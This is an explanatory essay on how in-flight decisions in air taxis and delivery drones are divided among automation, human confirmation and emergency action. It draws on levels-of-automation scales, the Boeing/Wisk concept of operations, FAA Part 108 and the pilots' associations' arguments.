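# Which in-flight decisions air taxis and drones may make themselves, and which need human confirmation

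## Air taxis, delivery drones and the decisions made in flight

Advanced air mobility is the industry's name for passenger and cargo flight with new aircraft, most of them electric and highly automated. It includes air taxis and delivery drones. An air taxi carries a few people over a distance they would otherwise drive. The usual design is an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, so it needs a pad instead of a runway. A delivery drone is far smaller, flies low, and carries only a parcel. In both, software now does much of what pilots used to do. Regulators and operators therefore have to decide which in-flight decisions the aircraft may make alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may make in an emergency for people to review afterwards.

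Aircraft already fly with nobody at the controls, though many of these flights are demonstrations. In November 2026 a two-seat aircraft from the Chinese firm EHang carried one passenger 380 metres along a runway in Yamanashi, Japan, on a pre-programmed route with no pilot on board, according to Africanews' *Japan* (2026). Two months earlier an aircraft with autonomy software from the American manufacturer Joby crossed the United States. The safety pilot on board made no control inputs over 3,199 miles, and people supervised from as far as 2,323 miles away, according to the company's own *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026). Neither flight is much of a guide to how aircraft would handle hard decisions, because the Japanese one was a short hop along a fixed line and the American one had a pilot in the cockpit who could have taken over. Joby and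 its rival Archer now expect their first US passenger operations in 2027, according to AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*.

### One air taxi flight and one parcel flight

WUSF's *An electric aircraft demonstration in Tampa offers a glimpse* (2026) covered a Joby air taxi's test flight on 30 October 2026 from St. Petersburg, Florida, to Tampa International Airport. The model seats a pilot and four passengers. Suppose some years from now four passengers make the same trip with no pilot on board.

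Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022), produced with the air taxi developer Wisk, describes how an uncrewed air taxi flight would work. Air traffic control clears the takeoff, and the manager of the vertiport (the landing site) authorises it. The aircraft takes off by itself, flies the cleared route and deals with hazards on the way, while a person in an operations centre monitors it and up to two other aircraft. Before landing, that person affirms both the landing slot and the automatic landing, and the vertiport manager verifies that the pad is safe. If the data link drops, the aircraft can still complete the whole flight plan. This is a design by companies that hope to operate this way, and it covers routine flights better than flights where something goes wrong.

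*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), describes a Penn State University simulation that serves here as a model for the parcel flight. It covers a day of cookie deliveries in which five small electric aircraft fly 30 missions, made up of 60 flights. In one such mission, a drone carries a box from a shop to somebody's garden and flies home, while a remote operator oversees it without ever having it in sight. Regulators call this BVLOS, flight beyond the visual line of sight of the person responsible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule for routine BVLOS flights, Part 108, in August 2025. The law gives it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final text, which has been under regulatory review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

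Between them, the two flights involve roughly these decisions:

| Decision | Air taxi over the bay | Parcel drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising the aircraft | Change rotor speeds to stay level in a gust | The same, at smaller scale |
| Starting the flight | Take off now or wait for the wind to drop | Leave on this battery or swap it |
| Following the route | Set speed, height and turns | Set speed, height and turns |
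| Avoiding traffic | Climb, turn or slow down for a helicopter | Give way to a low-flying light aircraft, or hold course |
| Changing the route | Go around a storm | Go around a crane |
| Continuing, turning back or diverting | Respond to a weak motor or a sick passenger | Respond to a headwind that drains the battery |
| Finishing the job | Land, or break off and try again | Release the parcel, or take it home because a child is standing below |
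| Flying on without a link | Complete the plan or land early | Complete the delivery, return or land |
| Choosing an emergency landing place | A field, an empty car park or the water | A verge, a flat roof or a patch of grass |

These decisions differ enormously in how long they can wait. Stabilising the aircraft cannot wait at all. According to Neogi and colleagues, every eVTOL design now under consideration uses an indirect flight control system, in which the pilot's stick sends a request to a computer that calculates what the rotors should do. They write that if this system failed catastrophically on an aircraft with eight rotors, it is unclear what a pilot could do to recover. By contrast, a decision to fly around a distant storm may leave minutes for discussion.

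The pilot in command is the person with final authority over a flight and legal responsibility for its safety, whether on board or remote. A supervisor is a person on the ground who watches one or more self-flying aircraft and can give high-level commands but does not steer. One person can be both, as in Boeing's concept, where the supervisor is legally the pilot in command of up to three aircraft at once. *Human control of AI systems* divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Much of this work happens before takeoff or after landing, so in flight the supervisor mainly monitors and intervenes.

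Lost link means loss of the radio or data connection between an aircraft and the people responsible for it. Detect and avoid refers to the sensors and software that an aircraft without a pilot on board uses to find other aircraft and keep clear of them. The software also needs a rule about who gives way, which is contentious in the US. Under the Part 108 proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, and more than half of the comments in the first round addressed right of way, as AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reported. The operational domain is the set of conditions (weather, area, traffic, equipment) in which a system is approved to operate. A drone approved for light wind and open suburbs is outside its domain in a gale, even if it is flying well.

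### Three tiers of decision

In the automated tier, the machine makes and carries out decisions without human confirmation. For example, when a gust tilts the air taxi over the bay, the flight computer speeds up some rotors and slows others.

In the human-confirmed tier, the machine may propose a decision but carries it out only after a person agrees. In Boeing's concept, for example, the aircraft can land itself but does so only after the supervisor confirms that it should.

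The emergency tier covers decisions that the aircraft makes alone because waiting would be dangerous. People review these decisions afterwards. Suppose an air taxi loses two motors mid-flight and cannot stay up for long. It picks a place to land and flies there, and investigators later study the recordings to judge the choice.

The examples only fix the meaning of the words. People who agree on the definitions still disagree about which decisions belong where.

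### The ten-level scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and sets out a finer scale of ten ways in which a person and a computer can divide a decision. The table below paraphrases the version that Inagaki (2003) reprints in *Adaptive Automation*, and its last column relates the scale to the tiers.

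| Level | What the computer does | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | None |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | None; the person chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | None; the person chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | None; the person chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human-confirmed |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Veto window |
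| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Emergency or automated |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Automated |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Automated |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Automated |

The human-confirmed tier is level 5. The other two tiers both begin at level 7, so the scale alone cannot separate them. It covers who acts and who is told, but not why the machine acted alone or what happens next. Inagaki places what he calls emergency logic, automation that starts without human initiation, at level 7 or higher. Level 7 is the natural place for the emergency tier as defined here, because people can hardly review a decision they were never told about. Routine decisions need less reporting, since a supervisor has no use for a message about every gust. However, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its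 human factors design standard, requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode and of any failure. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) summarises European guidance on AI in aviation, which defines its own levels of authority partly by whether a person can oversee every decision or only override some.

A veto window, level 6, is a short period in which a person can stop a proposed action that otherwise goes ahead. I think most of the confusion about it comes from describing it as a quick form of confirmation.

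A veto window differs from confirmation when nobody answers. Suppose the air taxi's battery is draining too fast and the software proposes diverting to a nearer pad while the supervisor is busy with another aircraft. If the diversion needs confirmation, the air taxi keeps heading for Tampa until somebody agrees, whereas with a fifteen-second veto window it diverts once the time runs out. A lost link has the same effect as a distracted supervisor, so a designer who chooses between confirmation (level 5) and a veto window (level 6) is also choosing what the aircraft does when it is cut off.

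Inagaki therefore holds that the person keeps final authority up to level 5, and that designs from level 6 up break the principle that a human must always have the last word. A veto window still falls short of full automation, because an attentive person can stop the action before it begins. At level 7, the person is told too late to do so. The veto's value depends on how long the window is and whether anyone is paying attention. In *Automation as alien*, which looks back on decades of work on such systems, Sheridan (2014) still treated how long automation should wait before seizing control as an open question.

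Inagaki rates the automatic ground collision avoidance system used in combat aircraft at level 6. When the system predicts that the aircraft will hit terrain, it first gives a "pull up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. To keep control, the pilot must therefore pull up in time, which is more demanding than pressing a button to refuse the computer's action.

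Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale, a single line from human control to computer autonomy, treats every gain for one as a loss for the other. He proposes measuring the two separately and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The objection has some force for air taxis, because an aircraft that flies itself from pad to pad could still give its supervisor clear displays, firm limits to set in advance and a reliable command to turn back. A level on the scale can describe one decision, but it summarizes a whole aircraft poorly.

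### Four stages within one decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work behind a single decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation for each stage separately.

The collision warning system on airliners, TCAS, is much more automated at some stages than at others. It tracks nearby aircraft and predicts collisions without help from the crew, so information gathering and analysis are highly automated. It also selects a manoeuvre and announces it, for instance "climb, climb", but it has no mechanism for moving the aircraft. The pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, because the system occasionally gives unnecessary warnings. Inagaki therefore puts TCAS at level 4 for both decision and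 action.

A low level of automation at the last stage preserves a human check but also leaves room for human slips. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as they got a terrain warning, but they did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the brake automatically at maximum thrust could have prevented the accident, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once. Under his proposal, the pilots would still decide whether to climb, and the machine would only retract the brake.

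A committee of the US National Research Council used the same division when it considered new air traffic control systems. According to Inagaki, it favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, apart from certain decision aids then in development. Pilots and their autopilots would carry out those decisions. This arrangement works less well for an aircraft with nobody on board. If detect and avoid software on the parcel drone only recommended a climb, it would have to send the advice over the data link to a remote operator and wait for an answer. The software must be able to fly the manoeuvre too, or the drone has no protection when the link fails.

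### What confirmation costs and what automation removes

Confirmation takes time and attention. A supervisor has to notice the request, understand the situation, decide and reply, while the aircraft keeps moving and using up its battery. Sheridan raises the same difficulty for air traffic controllers, asking whether those alerted by software to a looming collision will have enough time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, make a decision and get it to the aircraft. A supervisor of three air taxis may well be dealing with one of the others when a request arrives.

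Automation saves that time but removes a check that matters most when something happens that the designers did not foresee. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions figured in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. Because the sample contains only successful rescues, it cannot be used to estimate how often pilots make matters worse. It does show that people can solve problems for which there is no written procedure, an ability that an operator loses by taking them out of the decision.

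Automation also doesn't fully free the supervisor's attention. When a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the outcome, the person has to monitor the machine, which Neogi and colleagues count as an extra task. The cookie-delivery simulation tested this monitoring with a degraded battery that, if nobody caught it, would eventually send a drone out with too little energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when the checks took place. No form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly, and monitoring added to the workload and to the information team members had to exchange. The agents were computer models, so the result is weak evidence of how well real operators would do. But a person at a screen would face the same obstacles, such as checks delayed past the critical moment by a heavy workload.

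## The case for a pilot who commands and confirms

Aviation has traditionally put one person in charge of each flight, and pilots' organisations want to keep it that way. The main ones are the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American group that is the world's largest pilot union.

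Pilots' associations welcome automation that helps the pilot and oppose automation that replaces the pilot. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by ECA and IFALPA, states this position most precisely. An AI system should offer the pilot options, explain how it selected them and state how confident it is. The pilot then picks one, or none, and starts the action. If other automation acts on the AI's output, the pilot must be able to override it.

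If a motor weakened on the air taxi over Tampa Bay, these terms would let the software list the pads within reach and the battery charge left on arrival at each, but a pilot would choose the pad and start the diversion. That is level 2 or 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Read strictly, the terms require more human control than the human-confirmed tier (level 5), where the software may propose a single pad.

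The demand is looser for automation in general, including the ordinary autopilot. In *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, IFALPA asks that pilots always know the status of these systems and can take full control without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. An eVTOL can meet this demand only in part, because the stick always controls the rotors through a computer.

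### Accountability and the unforeseen

Pilots are accountable for what happens on a flight, so ECA and IFALPA argue that they need matching control over the systems involved and enough understanding to use it. The associations also warn that sharing a decision with a machine would make it unclear who is liable, and that people would then act to protect themselves. For instance, a supervisor might approve every diversion the software suggests for fear of being the only one blamed if a refusal went wrong.

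The argument holds only as long as pilots remain accountable. If the law instead held the operator or the manufacturer accountable for a diversion, a pilot could lose authority over it without being wronged. So the argument supports giving authority and accountability to the same party, but it doesn't show which party that should be.

The case therefore depends more on the claim that people can handle what designers did not foresee. ECA and IFALPA write that an experienced pilot can find solutions outside a system's logic, whereas an AI system may stop responding at the edge of its operational domain, or make up an answer without warning. In a 2024 white paper, ALPA quotes a joint FAA and NASA study in which two-pilot crews controlled the flight path better than lone pilots. The second pilot also brought extra experience. Crews used uneven engine thrust to help with a rudder trim problem,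 thought of a suitable but little-used airport at Grand Junction, Colorado, and realised that losing the generators would affect cabin pressure, an effect that was not on the checklist.

Some of these examples make a weaker case for a pilot than others. A database can list every airport in range, and an eVTOL's flight computer constantly redistributes thrust. Engineers can program such responses once someone has thought of them. The associations are concerned with situations nobody has anticipated, such as the malfunctions without a checklist that Neogi and colleagues counted, and these are inherently hard to test for.

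NTSB's *Closing Remarks before the Airline Pilots Association International Air Safety Forum*, a speech by the head of the US accident investigation board, describes a FedEx cargo flight that approached Austin, Texas, in darkness and freezing fog in February 2023. The controller cleared it to land, then cleared an airliner to take off from the same runway. The FedEx crew noticed the other aircraft and broke off the landing, preventing a disaster. Because a human also created the danger, the case is better evidence for a second, independent observer than for human judgement as such. Good traffic sensors might also have detected the conflict.

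The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* adds a reason for pilot authority that has little to do with skill. It calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, someone who can refuse when commercial pressure favours going ahead. For example, when an air taxi could leave now or wait for the wind to drop, software applies limits that a company set months earlier, but a pilot can choose to wait even if the wind is within those limits. However, the association also lists pressure from employers and fear of blame among the threats to pilots' independence, so this safeguard depends on how free pilots are to refuse.

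### The pilot in command in law

In the United States, federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3 establishes the pilot in command's authority and responsibility. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the FAA a written report afterwards if it asks for one. The European Cockpit Association points to the same authority in EU rules and in Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which contains standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation.

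The emergency power works much like the emergency tier, since the pilot acts first and explains later, but the power belongs to a person. If an air taxi with failing motors could reach a pad only by crossing closed airspace, its pilot in command could lawfully cross it. Software has no such power, so either a person must authorise the breach or regulators must allow for it in advance.

If the pilot in command is on the ground, as in Boeing's concept, and the link is lost, the pilot remains responsible for the flight but cannot command it. This violates ECA and IFALPA's principle that authority should match accountability, unless instructions given before the link was lost count as command.

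ICAO has nevertheless extended the idea of a responsible pilot, in stages, to aircraft with nobody on board. According to ICAO slides from 2025, rules of the air for remotely piloted aircraft have applied since 2012 and standards for licensing their pilots since 2022. Standards for their communications and international operation were due to apply in 2026. Freight News gave 26 November 2026 as the date for the airworthiness standards, which cover both the aircraft and the stations from which people fly them. When ICAO adopted the operating standards, it announced that operators will also need a certificate similar to an airline's.

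IFALPA's *Remote Pilots* (2019) defines a remote pilot as someone with duties essential to the flight who "manipulates the flight controls, as appropriate". The last two words allow for a supervisor who seldom or never steers. But they don't cover an aircraft that allows no human intervention, which AviationHunt's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* classes separately as autonomous. The new operating standards in ICAO's *Annex 6* cover only international flights by certificated aircraft, so they wouldn't apply to the trip to Tampa or the delivery to a garden.

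The 2025 Part 108 proposal for drones in the US moves away from the traditional pilot. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly. Numerous drone operators warned that the proposal would in effect rule out hands-on piloting. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reported that pilots' groups, including ALPA, objected to lighter training for drone operators and to the proposed right-of-way rules.

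### Air taxi rules that assume a pilot on board

The EU's current rules for carrying passengers in air taxis assume a pilot on board. *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2023), a proposal by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covered "manned" aircraft that take off and land vertically, and the EU adopted rules on that basis in 2024. Under the proposal, only people who already held an aeroplane or helicopter licence could fly the first air taxis, according to Flying's *Proposed Air Taxi Regulations Reveal Possible Future of eVTOL*. EASA describes having a pilot on board as the arrangement "to start off with".

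In the US, the FAA's 2024 rule on powered-lift aircraft, the category that includes eVTOLs, sets out how pilots qualify to fly them. Air taxi companies come under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter flights, which require at least one pilot, according to ALPA, a pilots' union. An air taxi flight with no pilot on board would therefore need new rules or an exemption. But the current rules could cover both an air taxi that a pilot flies by hand and one that flies itself while the pilot watches.

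### The European study of airliners with one pilot awake

The associations' best recent evidence comes from a study that EASA commissioned from NLR and DLR, the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined a proposal by aircraft manufacturers to let one pilot fly a large airliner alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Airline pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but in the study's simulator experiments the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. The main question was whether flying this way could be as safe as keeping two pilots at work throughout.

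The researchers described how a two-pilot crew handles a long series of situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, then worked out what would change in each if one pilot were alone. They drew on earlier literature, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots, and two experiments in Airbus simulators.

One hazard was that the lone pilot might fall ill. A colleague in the next seat is fairly good at noticing this. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, somebody noticed after 90 seconds on average, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would discover a collapse late and might miss a pilot who was only confused.

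Fatigue was also a problem. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The resting pilot may not be ready to take over immediately, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, during which a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

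In a simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport. With no second pilot to cross-check the choice, nobody corrected it until the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. This is a single case, but an air taxi supervisor would have to confirm the same kind of choice.

The evidence on workload was mixed. Pilots in the fatigue experiment rated their workload during the solo period as comfortable or lower. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. But a lone pilot's workload could become high during complex failures, and it varied a lot between crews.

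Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They were unlikely to conclude otherwise, because the manufacturers did not give them details of the equipment meant to make up for the lack of a second pilot. At least one of the experiments also had few participants.

### From airliners to air taxis and drones

EASA's study failed to demonstrate equal safety, which is different from demonstrating danger. EASA's summary, quoted in Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, limits the finding to current cockpit designs and to what the research could cover. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper submitted to ICAO by federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), cites the finding and then states that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", which the study did not show.

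The associations' better answer is that newcomers carry the burden of proof. IFALPA's *Introduction of Emerging Technology Aircraft in Civil Airspace* (2025) says that air taxis and drones should be at least as safe as existing aircraft. Under that standard, a regulator has reason enough to withhold approval if this level of safety has not been demonstrated, even if the new arrangement might turn out to be safe.

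The choice of benchmark aircraft matters, though. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, a companion report on flying with one pilot from takeoff to landing, note that regulators already allow this on many small aircraft. They do so partly because a crash would kill fewer people and because they accept a lower level of safety for small aeroplanes in general. An air taxi with four passengers is much closer to these than to an airliner. ALPA argues that the risk tolerance of small operators does not transfer to airlines. Its aim is to keep air taxi practices out of airliners, but the same reasoning counts against applying an airline study to air taxis. IFALPA's demand for one level of safety in shared airspace would remove the difference in standards, but ALPA calls that difference appropriate.

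The findings on incapacitation apply directly to an air taxi with one pilot on board. The companion report cites US accident data from the 1980s. In charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. In the 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Accident records probably miss some lone pilots who fell ill and still landed, but those missing cases are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Air taxis also spend their whole flight fairly near the ground, where a slow handover is most dangerous.

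This result is awkward for the associations, because a second pilot would solve the problem but take one of five seats on Joby's aircraft, and the other solution is automation that can land the aircraft by itself. The companion report similarly concludes that an airliner with one pilot must in practice be able to fly autonomously, and that the pilot's contribution is decision-making when something unforeseen happens. That role is substantial, and the associations defend it most strongly, but it is much narrower than flying the aircraft.

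With nobody on board, illness in the cockpit, grogginess and loss of cabin pressure no longer threaten the pilot. If the parcel drone's operator faints, the effect is about the same as losing the link, which the drone has to cope with anyway. A cross-check is still needed. The companion report also warns that a person on the ground who watches flights and steps in only when something goes wrong may be bored for long periods and then suddenly overloaded. It concludes that the effects on performance are not well enough understood, and it questions the security and reliability of the link. For drones, IFALPA's *Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS)* accepts remote operation if trained and accountable people oversee it.

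ALPA also quotes ECA, which asks why technology good enough to replace a pilot isn't installed now, with both pilots still there, to make flying safer still. EASA has gone some way towards this. According to Gilbert, it wants evidence that new cockpit technology is beneficial in normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. The equivalent for air taxis would be a long period of self-flying with a pilot on board. Operators would record each time the pilot overruled the software and work out afterwards whether the pilot was right. Joby's flight across the United States is one entry in such a record, but it would take a great many more to cover the rare events on which the associations base their case.

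### Jobs and money

Critics can reply that pilots' unions would oppose these changes however safe they were, because their members' jobs are at stake. *Airline Pilots in the Age of AI* (Harvey, 2026) does describe the technology as an existential threat to airline pilots. *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article in ALPA's own magazine, reports that 175 pilots met elected officials at the union's latest lobbying event, and that 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting two-pilot crews. IFALPA wants remote pilots to be represented within the pilot community, so requiring a trained pilot for every drone could bring in members.

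ALPA's president answered the charge in Fortune (2024) by writing that the push to remove pilots is about profit. He cited a survey in which nearly 80% of American adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. The union commissioned that survey, which measures comfort rather than risk. But the companies do have money at stake, since ALPA's white paper cites an estimate that removing the pilot could cut an eVTOL's total costs by as much as 23%. The profit motive is less clear in the airline proposal, because Rutten and colleagues expected no such savings unless regulators also allowed longer duty hours.

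The European researchers consulted pilin associations as well as manufacturers. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists IFALPA and ECA among the key stakeholders, alongside Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. Neither the 51 airline recoveries nor the diversion error in the simulator depends on anyone's opinion of automation. The fatigue ratings deserve more caution because they came from pilots, who may have had their own views about flying alone.

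## The case for automated flight under a human supervisor

Companies that want to fly without a pilot on board agree with the pilots' associations that people are most useful when something rare and complicated happens, but they draw a different conclusion. In their view, a pilot should not spend most of a flight holding an altitude and a heading. Software should do that work, and one person on the ground should watch several aircraft and deal with the occasional hard problem.

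### Frequent tasks, rare tasks and wages

Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* assigns the aircraft the tasks that come up often or cannot wait, which frees the supervisor for rare, complex ones. Wisk presents this as the next step in a long trend. Computers have already taken over the work of the navigators and flight engineers that airliners once carried, and by Wisk's count they now perform about 93% of the functions on an airliner.

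The 93% figure is weak evidence because it gives every function equal weight, and the other 7% could include choosing where to land after an engine failure. The history of shrinking crews is better evidence, but it covers crews only down to two pilots, so it can't show what happens when nobody is on board.

Some tasks are rare, complex and urgent at once. If the air taxi over Tampa Bay loses two motors, it has the kind of problem Wisk wants people to concentrate on, but there is no time to ask them. Wisk puts speed first and designs the aircraft to respond to system failures itself. The supervisor still handles rare problems that can wait a little, such as a closed landing pad or an instruction from air traffic control, but this is a smaller job than "the complex tasks" suggests.

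Having one person supervise several drones also lowers the cost of each delivery. Suppose a parcel flight takes 20 minutes and the supervisor costs $30 an hour. With one supervisor per drone, labour costs $10 per parcel, which is more than most people would pay for delivery of a box of cookies. With one supervisor for ten drones, it costs $1. No plausible improvement in batteries or motors would offset the $9 difference.

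The number of aircraft per supervisor matters less for air taxis than for parcel drones. If a pilot costs $90 an hour, labour on a 20-minute flight with four passengers costs $7.50 per passenger. A supervisor on the same pay overseeing three aircraft would cut that to $2.50. Removing the pilot from the aircraft also saves weight, as Boeing points out, and frees a seat. On an aircraft the size of Joby's, a fifth passenger would raise capacity by a quarter. But the operator gains that seat even if each aircraft still has its own pilot on the ground. The claim that large fleets are unaffordable with one person per aircraft is therefore very strong for parcels but only moderately strong for passengers.

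### What the aircraft decides in the Boeing and Wisk concept

Boeing and Wisk published a second version of their concept in 2023. It covers aircraft carrying four to six passengers on trips of 30 to 60 nautical miles. The companies expect pilots to be on board until about 2028. They expect each supervisor to oversee up to three aircraft from 2028 to 2032, and "many" after that.

Under the concept, people have a different amount of control over each kind of behaviour. Nobody can intervene in stability control. In contingencies and emergencies, the aircraft selects from a fixed set of responses without needing direct supervision, though a person may step in. Ordinary navigation follows a fixed sequence that a person must start and supervise.

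People therefore have the most say over routine flight and the least over dangerous moments. Boeing and Wisk clearly designed for this, because their aim was to use human judgement where there is time for it. The arrangement would seem backwards if the purpose of a human check were to catch the worst mistakes.

A fleet manager on the ground prepares what the concept calls a mission intent: the route, timing, expected battery use and alternative landing sites. The supervisor accepts or rejects it. Once they accept it, they become responsible for the aircraft's safety and have the final say on changes to the plan. A mission management system on board carries out the plan by sending commands to a second system that handles the rotors and control surfaces.

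For the trip to Tampa, the division would look roughly like this:

| Situation | What the aircraft does | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A gust tilts the aircraft | Corrects it | Nothing |
| Normal cruise | Flies the accepted plan | Override the plan, or command a new heading or height |
| A storm lies across the route | Detects it and can avoid it | Choose another route from a stored set |
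| A collision is imminent | Manoeuvres at once | Command the return to course afterwards |
| A motor or battery fails | Starts a stored procedure and notifies the supervisor | Override the procedure |
| The link drops | Tries to regain it and flies on under the last clearance | Inform air traffic control by other means |

Changes to the mission intent normally need the supervisor's approval. Boeing lets the aircraft act without approval in two cases, to avoid a collision and to follow its stored procedures when the link is down.

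The motor failure is harder to classify. The aircraft acts immediately, with no veto window, as in the emergency tier, but the supervisor can reverse the decision while the aircraft is carrying it out. A supervisor who disagrees with a diversion must therefore turn around an aircraft already on its way, and each minute of hesitation uses battery charge that the alternative would need.

When a passenger falls ill, the supervisor ought to choose the destination, although Boeing lists medical emergencies among the events for which onboard automation mainly starts the response. The aircraft can fly to the nearest pad without help, but that pad may be far from a hospital, and there are minutes to spare for a person to decide. Boeing's concept also puts hospitality staff in the operations centre to talk to passengers, and they would probably learn more about the patient than any onboard sensor.

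### Why the supervisor is not called a pilot

According to Boeing, the supervisor "will not function as a remote pilot", because automation on board and on the ground does the piloting. Wisk's control stations have no stick or pedals. A supervisor can send the aircraft to another landing site, pass on an instruction from air traffic control or order an immediate precautionary landing, and the aircraft determines how to carry out the command.

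Boeing's concept still gives the supervisor much of a pilot's legal position, including command of the flight, even though the supervisor has no means to fly the aircraft. Boeing wants this so that its flights can meet the existing legal definitions of a pilot and a pilot's duties.

Calling the operator a supervisor also affects who can do the job. Wisk says that supervisors could come from a wider pool than pilots, including wheelchair users whom medical rules now keep out of airline cockpits. It was still working out with the FAA and NASA what qualifications they would need, and it had tested its controls on both pilots and non-pilots. If the work is choosing among safe options on a screen, hand-flying skill may well be unnecessary. But supervisors would still need to understand weather, batteries and air traffic procedures, because without that knowledge they could only approve what the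 software proposes.

### Deterministic logic

Wisk describes its decision-making software as deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same response. If a particular motor fails at the same point on the route with the same battery charge, the aircraft will always choose the same landing pad. Engineers can test this case before anyone boards, and a supervisor can learn what to expect. Boeing's concept further limits the aircraft's choices, except in stability control, to tasks that designers defined in advance.

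Software that selects from a fixed list of procedures can't invent a new one. This partly addresses ECA and IFALPA's fear that an AI system might make up an answer at the edge of its operational domain.

A deterministic system can still choose a bad option, and it will repeat the mistake under the same conditions. If a sensor shows a full battery when the battery is nearly empty, the aircraft will reliably choose a pad it cannot reach. A fixed list also has no option for an event its designers didn't imagine, which is the case the pilots' associations care about most. Determinism makes the aircraft easier to test and supervise, but it doesn't replace a person who can improvise, and a supervisor restricted to stored routes and simple commands can't improvise much either.

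### The human as last resort

Butterworth-Hayes, in *Wisk Aero's latest ConOps*, objects that the concept leaves the supervisor's role in a crisis unclear. It doesn't specify which incidents would require the supervisor to change the flight path, how severe they would have to be, or how much control would then pass to the ground. He asks what more a supervisor would need to know or do if the aircraft can already handle the full range of hazards. He also points out that outside companies supplying traffic and weather services might eventually help manage the flight path, which would add another party to the decision.

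Boeing and Wisk list the supervisor's commands and name the situations in which the aircraft doesn't wait for approval. They are much vaguer about when a supervisor should overrule an emergency procedure. Boeing says only that the supervisor can do so "if necessary", and it describes intervention in hazard avoidance as possible but not required.

A sensible rule would be for supervisors to overrule the aircraft when they have information it lacks. If an air taxi selects an empty car park for an emergency landing, and the supervisor has just heard that a street market is opening there, the supervisor has a good reason to send it elsewhere. The case for overruling it is much weaker when the supervisor has only the aircraft's own data and less time than the software had to analyse it. Operators could design training and displays around this rule by working out in advance which information is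 likely to reach supervisors before it reaches the aircraft.

Butterworth-Hayes also expects the public to want reassurance that a person can take back control after, say, a bird strike. Wisk's design doesn't offer this, so the supervisor couldn't fly the aircraft by hand if the software that keeps it level failed. Neogi and colleagues warned that even a pilot on board an eVTOL might not be able to do so. But passengers who hear that a human is watching may assume that person could rescue them, so companies should tell them plainly that they would depend on the aircraft's own backup systems.

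### Part 108: supervision for drones

The FAA's Part 108 proposal (2025) sets out a similar, and in some respects more radical, division of work for drones. The rule would cover purposes such as parcel delivery, farming and surveying. It would not apply to air taxis, because carrying people would remain prohibited (DLA Piper, 2025).

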